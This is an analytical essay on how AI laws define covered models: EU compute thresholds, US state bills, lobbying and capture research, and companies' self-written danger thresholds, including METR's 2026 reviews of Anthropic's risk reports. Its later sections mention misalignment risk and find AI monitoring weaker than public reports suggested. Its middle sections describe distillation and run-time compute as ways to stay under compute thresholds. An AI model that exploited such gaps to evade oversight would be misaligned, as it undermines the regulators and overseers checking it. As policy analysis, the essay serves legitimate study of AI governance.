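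Another part of the definition excludes some ingredients that drug companies studied before anyone sold them as supplements. A House bill introduced in September 2026 would narrow this exclusion (Daniells, 2026, *New bill seeks to fix drug preclusion provision*). Several trade associations welcomed the bill, but Fabricant's association opposes it, arguing in NutraIngredients' *Drug preclusion* (2026) that the bill would add the exclusion to the law's list of prohibited acts.

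On November 16, FDA (2026) proposed to lift the exclusion for one ingredient, N-acetyl-L-cysteine (NAC), the first time it has used its power to do so. In 2022 the agency had concluded that products containing NAC could not legally be supplements, but let companies keep selling them. It now reports that it found no safety concerns, that companies have sold NAC for over 30 years, and that consumers still want it. As with peanut butter, years of sales outside the definition have become an argument for changing the definition. The public can comment until mid-January 2027.

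## Which AI models the law covers, 2021–2026

Congress created a legal class for vitamins and herbal capsules only after they had been on sale for decades, but the first lawmakers to classify AI had much less time to learn about it. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them for. Software that screened job applicants or marked exams was "high risk" and carried strict duties, while most other software carried few or none. GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had released in 2020, fitted this scheme badly because customers could use it for almost anything.

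### OpenAI and the "high risk" label

By 2022 European lawmakers were considering whether general-purpose AI systems should count as high risk by default. High-risk systems had to meet requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight, so OpenAI had good reason to want its systems excluded. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the company's lobbying, based on documents that Time magazine obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it acknowledged that customers could use the model for high-risk purposes.

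One proposed amendment would have classed a system as high risk if it generated text or images that could falsely appear human-made and authentic. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop it and rely on the Act's labeling rules instead. It also wanted exceptions within education and employment, so that drafting a job description, or exam questions for a teacher to check, would not count as high risk. OpenAI described its safeguards at length, apparently to suggest that they were enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Microsoft and Google had made the related argument that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a risky task, not on those that build it.

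The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put models like GPT-3 in a separate class of "foundation models" with fewer duties, a change OpenAI told Time it had supported. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, said that a new exemption for systems that merely aid human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The company's intent and actions are well documented, but its effect on the outcome is less certain. Larger companies wanted much the same thing, and ChatGPT's release gave lawmakers their own reasons to rethink the categories. The amendment was also badly drafted, because almost any fluent paragraph could pass for a person's. A program for writing birthday cards would have faced the same requirements as one that rejects job applicants. Dropping the amendment was consistent with the Act's aims of protecting health,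 safety and fundamental rights. If any of these changes was regulatory capture, it was most likely the exemption for systems that only assist people. That exemption is harder to reconcile with the Act's aims, because a manager with 500 applications may simply accept the computer's ranking.

### The European line at 10^25

France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models in the last months of negotiation. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that companies had tried to raise the compute threshold and widen an exemption for open-source models. Two of them independently named Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister who had joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

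The Act as passed in 2024 divides general-purpose models into a lower and an upper class. Developers of any general-purpose model must document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of a model in the upper class, "with systemic risk", must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. A model is in this class if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The open-source exemption covers some of the lower class's duties and none of the upper class's, so Mistral's side got only part of what it wanted.

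The Act gives no number for the lower boundary. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set one at 10^23 FLOP. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or transcribe speech does not count, however much computing its training used.

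The Commission had suggested a threshold of 10^22 in its draft, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It explained that the draft's examples below 10^23 came from academic groups and research charities, which it had not meant to regulate. It then listed eight widely used models of roughly the right size, seven of them at or above about 10^23. Like the peanut butter makers, the Commission took its threshold from what was already on the market. But the change is unlikely to be a case of capture, because anyone can check the Commission's reasoning and the higher threshold mostly freed small developers. The leading companies' models were far above either figure.

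### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, the guidelines estimate training compute, C, with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

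A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. The same model trained on 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP and is covered. The two versions would probably perform almost identically. Any numerical threshold separates some similar models, and it matters more whether a company can easily choose which side its model falls on.

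Developers may instead estimate compute from hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The last figure can be hard to determine. The guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30 percent in the developer's best judgment, so a company could honestly report 9 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.02 × 10^25.

The guidelines close some obvious loopholes. A company cannot split one long training process into two "models", because everything it does to a model after the main training run starts counts towards the same compute total. If it merges several models, it must add up the compute used for all of them. It must also estimate the total before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

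### What the count misses

Since 2024, developers have sold models that work through a problem at length before answering. The same model can often solve harder problems when given more computation per question, but computation at run time does not count toward the training-computation threshold. The extra training that teaches a model to reason this way does count, because it changes the parameters. A developer that moves spending from training to run time can therefore make its models more capable without approaching the threshold. There are good commercial reasons to do this, so the shift alone would not prove evasion.

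Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model with a trillion parameters, then has it generate a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then uses this text, with other data, to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the small model's total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the threshold. That total includes the compute used to generate the text, even text the company discards, but not the compute used to train the large model.

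There is a case for leaving out that computation. If it counted, a model small enough to run on a phone would be presumed to be among the most advanced in the world because of the model it learned from. The exclusion for synthetic text that anyone can download is more questionable. The Commission leaves it out because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. That is true of text they find on the internet, but a company can recognize text it generated and published itself.

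The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the upper class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and a developer whose model is above the line can argue that it is not among the most advanced. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't win an exemption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats these as a way of meeting the duties. OpenAI had relied on much the same argument about the high-risk class in its 2022 white paper, so the company's view did not prevail on this point.

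A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company can't find out or estimate that figure for a model in the upper class, it uses a third of 10^25 instead. Most businesses that adapt a model will use far less compute than this. But a modification that removes a model's safeguards with little compute could matter more than one that uses a lot to improve its command of one language.

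The 10^25 threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, although an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review among the year's priorities. The Commission can change the number without a new act of Parliament. Raising it would relieve many companies of duties, but it would also bring the threshold closer to the Act's phrase "the most advanced models", so the companies' gain would be poor evidence of capture. A better objection to raising it is that a model can remain dangerous after others overtake it.

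The choice has had financial consequences since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

### Ten times higher in America

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to tell the federal government about the training, their security measures and the results of safety tests. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to qualify. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at roughly a fifth of the threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Companies had little reason to object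 to a threshold that none of their products was known to have crossed, but that doesn't show that they chose it. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and let the Commerce Department revise both. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The number stayed in use in state law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. Start-ups and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, feared that the second clause would eventually cover their models as training became more efficient. Wiener removed that clause and added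 a condition that training cost more than $100 million.

That amendment made the category easier to apply but less effective. A company can look up what it spent, whereas people could argue for years over whether a model "performs as well as" another. But the performance clause was the only part that would have covered a cheap model with dangerous abilities. An identifiable group asked for the change and benefited from it, though there was also a respectable public reason for it, since a law about catastrophes should not frighten five-person companies. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that is too little to establish capture.

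Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked mostly for changes to enforcement, including dropping a proposed new agency, and Wiener accepted many of them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous. His criticism of the definition was fair, but the veto left California with no definition. The veto was what the opponents wanted, but it is hard to say whether they caused it, since some prominent AI researchers also opposed the bill and others supported it.

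Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with lighter duties. Developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law kept the 10^26 threshold for a "frontier model" but replaced the $100 million training cost with a test of company size. The fullest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed.

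### New York deletes distillation

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a more elaborate definition. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost of over $5 million. The law applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models.

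Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold, and deleted both the cost floor and the clause on distillation.

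The amendments narrowed the law for some companies and widened it for others, as three invented cases show.

| Company | Main duties under the original act | Main duties as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $50 million; spends $150 million training a model above 10^26 | yes | no |
| Revenue of $2 billion; trains a model above 10^26 for $80 million | no | yes |
| Revenue of $2 billion; distills six models from a rival's frontier model for $20 million each, all below 10^26 | yes | no |

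Deleting the cost floor was sensible because computing gets cheaper, so a floor in dollars would have excluded more large models each year. A wish to match California explains the deletion of the distillation clause better than Hochul's complaint about specificity does, since "$5 million" is as specific as "10^26". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's wording replaced much of the text. Sharing one definition saves companies some legal work and does the public little harm where the two states' definitions are equally good, but California's was weaker on distillation, and New York adopted it.

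The documented request came from Governor Hochul. Technology trade groups had opposed the act, which gave them a motive, but their opposition doesn't show that companies sought this deletion or that Hochul agreed to it because of them. Companies will have another chance to influence the details, because the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules.

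### Illinois and Congress

Illinois copied both thresholds. Its SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and applies certain provisions only to those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to American Legal Blogger. Three states now use these thresholds, so any gaps they leave in California's coverage also exist in the other two.

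The Illinois law imposes heavier duties than California's, however. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. A company that accepted the definition because California's duties were mild can't count on other states' duties being mild too.

According to Capitol News Illinois, Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president had not acted because many of them were "captive to special interests". That is an accusation of the simplest form of corrosive capture, in which an industry avoids any rule at all. Companies have lobbied, but Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no industry opposes, so its inaction is weak evidence that companies caused it.

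"The strongest AI bills yet", published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which had become law by then. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block models without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. A company gains more from avoiding a rule that requires permission to sell its model than from avoiding one that requires it to publish a document, so lobbying over the definitions will probably intensify if any of the stricter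 bills advances.

### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue threshold in the state laws is a step towards defining coverage by company instead of by model. "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance", by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), proposes regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and identifying them by a measure such as spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties would then apply to how the company runs its business, including its security and its use of unreleased models.

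This avoids several of the problems above. A company could not escape the law by keeping a model just under 10^26, distilling it, or moving computation to run time, because none of these changes the company's size. Small firms would know that they were exempt. But a firm with a modest budget could still build something dangerous, perhaps by distilling a rival's model, and a law based on company size would not cover it. Companies could also hide their size by splitting up, unless the law counts affiliates together, as California's does.

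A developer's duties also depend on whether the law measures revenue or spending. A laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train enormous models before it has sold anything. A spending test, like the one in New York's original act, would cover that laboratory, but a revenue test leaves it with lighter duties until it has customers. Revenue suits a legislature that wants to protect start-ups, but it is a poor proxy for danger because a lack of sales doesn't make a model safer.

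### What studies of AI lobbying have measured

The two main studies of the industry's influence are much more useful for showing how companies try to shape policy than how often they succeed. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts in government, universities and campaign groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials discuss) came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control of information in 9.

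The interviewers showed the experts a table of possible methods and asked which mattered most, so the table probably influenced the answers. The experts were also chosen partly for convenience. The count of 15 out of 17 therefore shows wide concern among people who study the subject, but not how common the problem is. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to prove that a policy has moved away from the public interest.

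Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a more alarming conclusion and call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 methods of capture, looked for them in 100 news articles, and found 249 instances. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the time of three international AI summits, which the researchers narrowed down from more than 24,000 search results, partly by looking for words such as "openai", "musk" and "antitrust" in the headlines.

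The selection of articles strongly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles in the first group and 3 percent of the 75 in the second. Coding the articles also took a lot of judgment. Two people coded each one separately, and at first they chose exactly the same methods for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion and dropped any labels they could not agree on.

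The study also uses "capture" more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. Some of its most frequent methods are disregarding existing laws and misinterpreting them, mostly in disputes over copyright, privacy, labor and competition. But a company that breaks copyright law hasn't necessarily influenced any rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, and that their results can't link any method to a regulatory outcome. The 249 instances are best read as a list of what reporters noticed. Perrigo's seven-page white paper is stronger evidence about a particular clause than either study, because readers can compare it with the drafts from before and after.

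### The charge that AI companies want strict rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had just published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks argued that Anthropic was stirring up state regulation that harmed start-ups. His argument applies Stigler's theory to AI, with safety rules in place of the old limits on oil imports.

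Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company would prefer a single national standard. The first point is the strongest, because Anthropic was well above the revenue threshold and most start-ups were far below it, so the most extensive duties fell on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

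The reply doesn't fully answer the charge, though. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they spend nothing more while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already published a safety policy of the kind SB 53 requires, so compliance cost it little. The same paperwork will be a larger share of costs for a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue. This would be evidence that Anthropic benefits from the law, but Sacks would also need evidence that it sought the law for that reason. The company's long-standing public worry about catastrophic risk explains its conduct at least as well.

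OpenAI had faced a similar suspicion in 2023, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, since licensing is a classic barrier to entry. But in its European white paper, written eight months earlier, OpenAI had requested only lighter duties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, likewise observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out.

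Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought that AI companies had no reason to build barriers because their products were not yet profitable, which was more plausible in early 2024 than it is now. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. That still holds for companies that want to train the largest models, but not for the many that distill or adapt an existing one. Those who allege regulatory capture have interests as well, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about it. Their examples include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI start-ups and has campaigned against regulation.

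An argument like Sacks's is more persuasive about open-weight models, though it then concerns the law's duties more than its definition. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not cause catastrophes. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor for misuse and withdraw access, but a company that publishes the parameters can't take them back. This duty would therefore have burdened Meta, which published its models, more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which sold access to theirs. But OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading closed companies had designed it to hurt their open rivals.

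## Danger thresholds and AGI definitions written by AI companies, 2019–2026

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, but each developer decides which abilities would make a model dangerous and how to test for them. The leading companies were already writing such plans voluntarily. An AI company with a safety policy writes the definition, runs the test and can revise both, whereas distillers and carmakers had to persuade an official to adopt the definition they wanted.

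### How the policies work

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three work in roughly the same way. The company names an ability that would make severe harm more likely, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree significant help in making a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has that ability, the company is supposed to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security to prevent theft of the model.

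The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, once the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment confirmed they were enough.

These thresholds, like the performance clause that Wiener removed from SB 1047, can cover a small but dangerous model. However, people can disagree for a long time about what counts as "significant help".

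Companies have sometimes accepted the inconvenience of stricter safeguards when they were unsure whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

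OpenAI's first framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was medium or lower. It published a second version on April 15, 2025, the day before it released its o3 and o4-mini models. This version kept only the high and critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage policies and its rules for how models behave.

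OpenAI also changed its danger thresholds for biology. In 2023, a model reached the high level if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector". In 2025, a model reached that level if it enabled novices to make known threats. Helping an expert create a new threat counted only at the critical level, and only if the threat was "highly dangerous". The company also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

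Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example. The September 2025 version dropped the number and applied the threshold to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google said it had sharpened its definitions to pick out the most critical threats. But a threshold that depends on past use gives less warning than one that depends on what a model could do.

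That revision came eight weeks before the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Such timing is weak evidence of motive, because when a company releases several models a year, almost any revision will fall close to a release. The wording of a revision and the company's stated reasons for it are more useful evidence.

### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has revised its policy most often and documented the changes best. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, is the ninth version, and five of the nine date from 2026. It ends with a log of the changes and the reasons for them, so readers can check how the thresholds have changed.

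The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching the threshold automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, a week before releasing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic changed the threshold to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said the abilities it had originally described did not justify the stricter safeguards.

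The same revision replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger, and extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its latest evaluations had been three days late under the old rule. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish a safety margin the policy required, because its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. The delay hardly matters, but the second lapse is a fair argument for revising the policy, since Anthropic had promised a measurement it did not know how to make.

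In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. That is probably true, but the explanation doesn't address a benefit of the old commitment, which was that a company writing a test early can't know whether its next model will pass.

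On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to apply for the first time. This was the smallest of the edits. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that people seeking weapons advice were more likely to trick the model into giving it than to steal the model, so the few employees capable of theft added little risk. The argument is reasonable, but making the change so close to the release makes it less convincing.

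### The end of the unconditional promise

Until 2026, Anthropic committed in its policy not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. On February 10, 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

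The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

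The argument is serious, but every developer can make it at the same time, and OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on similar reasoning. If each company makes its strictest safeguards depend on what the others do, a threshold may not stop any of them. Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay development if necessary. One applies if it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, and the other if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk. Both conditions require knowledge about competitors that Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

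### What it means to double the pace of progress

The threshold for automated research matters because AI that improves AI could quickly bring on the other dangers. Anthropic has described this threshold in several ways.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" |
| March 2025 | A lower level for AI that fully automates entry-level research, and a higher one for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
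| February 2026 | AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | As in February, but clearly about progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to more acceleration |

Under the July version, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also cross the threshold.

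The choice of reading seems to have mattered a good deal, although Anthropic described the April edit as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. Suppose that in a normal year a developer triples its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient. Its training then becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three triplings in a year instead of one, so research on methods has to go three times as fast.

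Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must speed up by even more than that, because they need compute for experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, the pace of research rises with the square root of the product of labor and compute. Going three times as fast with the same compute for experiments then takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

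Doubling researchers' productivity would therefore have crossed the threshold on one reading of the February text but fallen far short on the other. Anthropic says it always meant the higher threshold, which is believable because the February text was about years of progress.

The July revision also clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but something else was slowing it down, leaving overall progress level. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The new wording took effect one week before Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report.

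### The outside test of 2026

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning about this threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought it showed little about the level of risk.

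Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document, in mid-August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

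The private version was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but "less than two" places the company clearly below its own threshold.

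METR then made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

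Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have brought the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubled pace that is plausibly due in large part to AI, so AI doesn't have to account for the whole increase.

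The index is too noisy to show whether the company is above or below two, but it does show that the August wording was too reassuring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

That same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, argued that the company had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

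Under the policy, meeting the threshold on expectation has the same effect as meeting it on observation. The main difference is that if Anthropic had said it observed a doubling in November, readers would have asked when the doubling began and whether Anthropic had missed it in the August report. Still, including expectations was good drafting because it let the company declare the threshold met without waiting for the measurements to settle, which Google's phrase "has been used" would not allow.

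The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Models over the threshold count as "highly capable", so a heavily redacted risk report that covers them must have a full outside review. The company's plans for this level also include ambitious security projects and searchable logs of all critical development work. A company selling shares has separate legal reasons to disclose a risk early, so the admission is weaker evidence of how well the policy constrains Anthropic than a delayed product would be.

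### What the public could not see

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said the redacted information was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than embarrassment, since publishing a faster way to train models might increase the danger the threshold is about. But the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the argument that AI caused most of the acceleration.

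Even the benchmark figures depend on inside access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Including more unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have preferred fewer redactions. He also supported a call for Congress to subpoena the full version.

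In October, METR had reviewed another part of the August report, in which Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

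The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. Someone who read only the public report would have reached the same rating but been too confident in the monitoring.

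### The argument over self-written thresholds

The companies argue for writing and revising their own thresholds on the grounds that the science is young and detailed rules go out of date. Anthropic's changelog gives examples, including test methods that new research had overtaken. The FTC's long-lived tar guidance supports their argument, and an AI threshold would go out of date much faster.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of only confirming that a company met the ones it chose.

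The need for revision leaves open who should do it. NHTSA could change its definition of a light truck too, but it had to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

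The 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy strengthened it in some ways, adding regular risk reports, disclosure of redactions and new powers for the Trust. But the revisions have tended to replace fixed commitments with the company's own judgment. There is no statute to measure these changes against, so the nearest substitute is Anthropic's original promise. Anthropic clearly and deliberately moved the policy away from that promise. Whether the public lost as a result depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world less safe.

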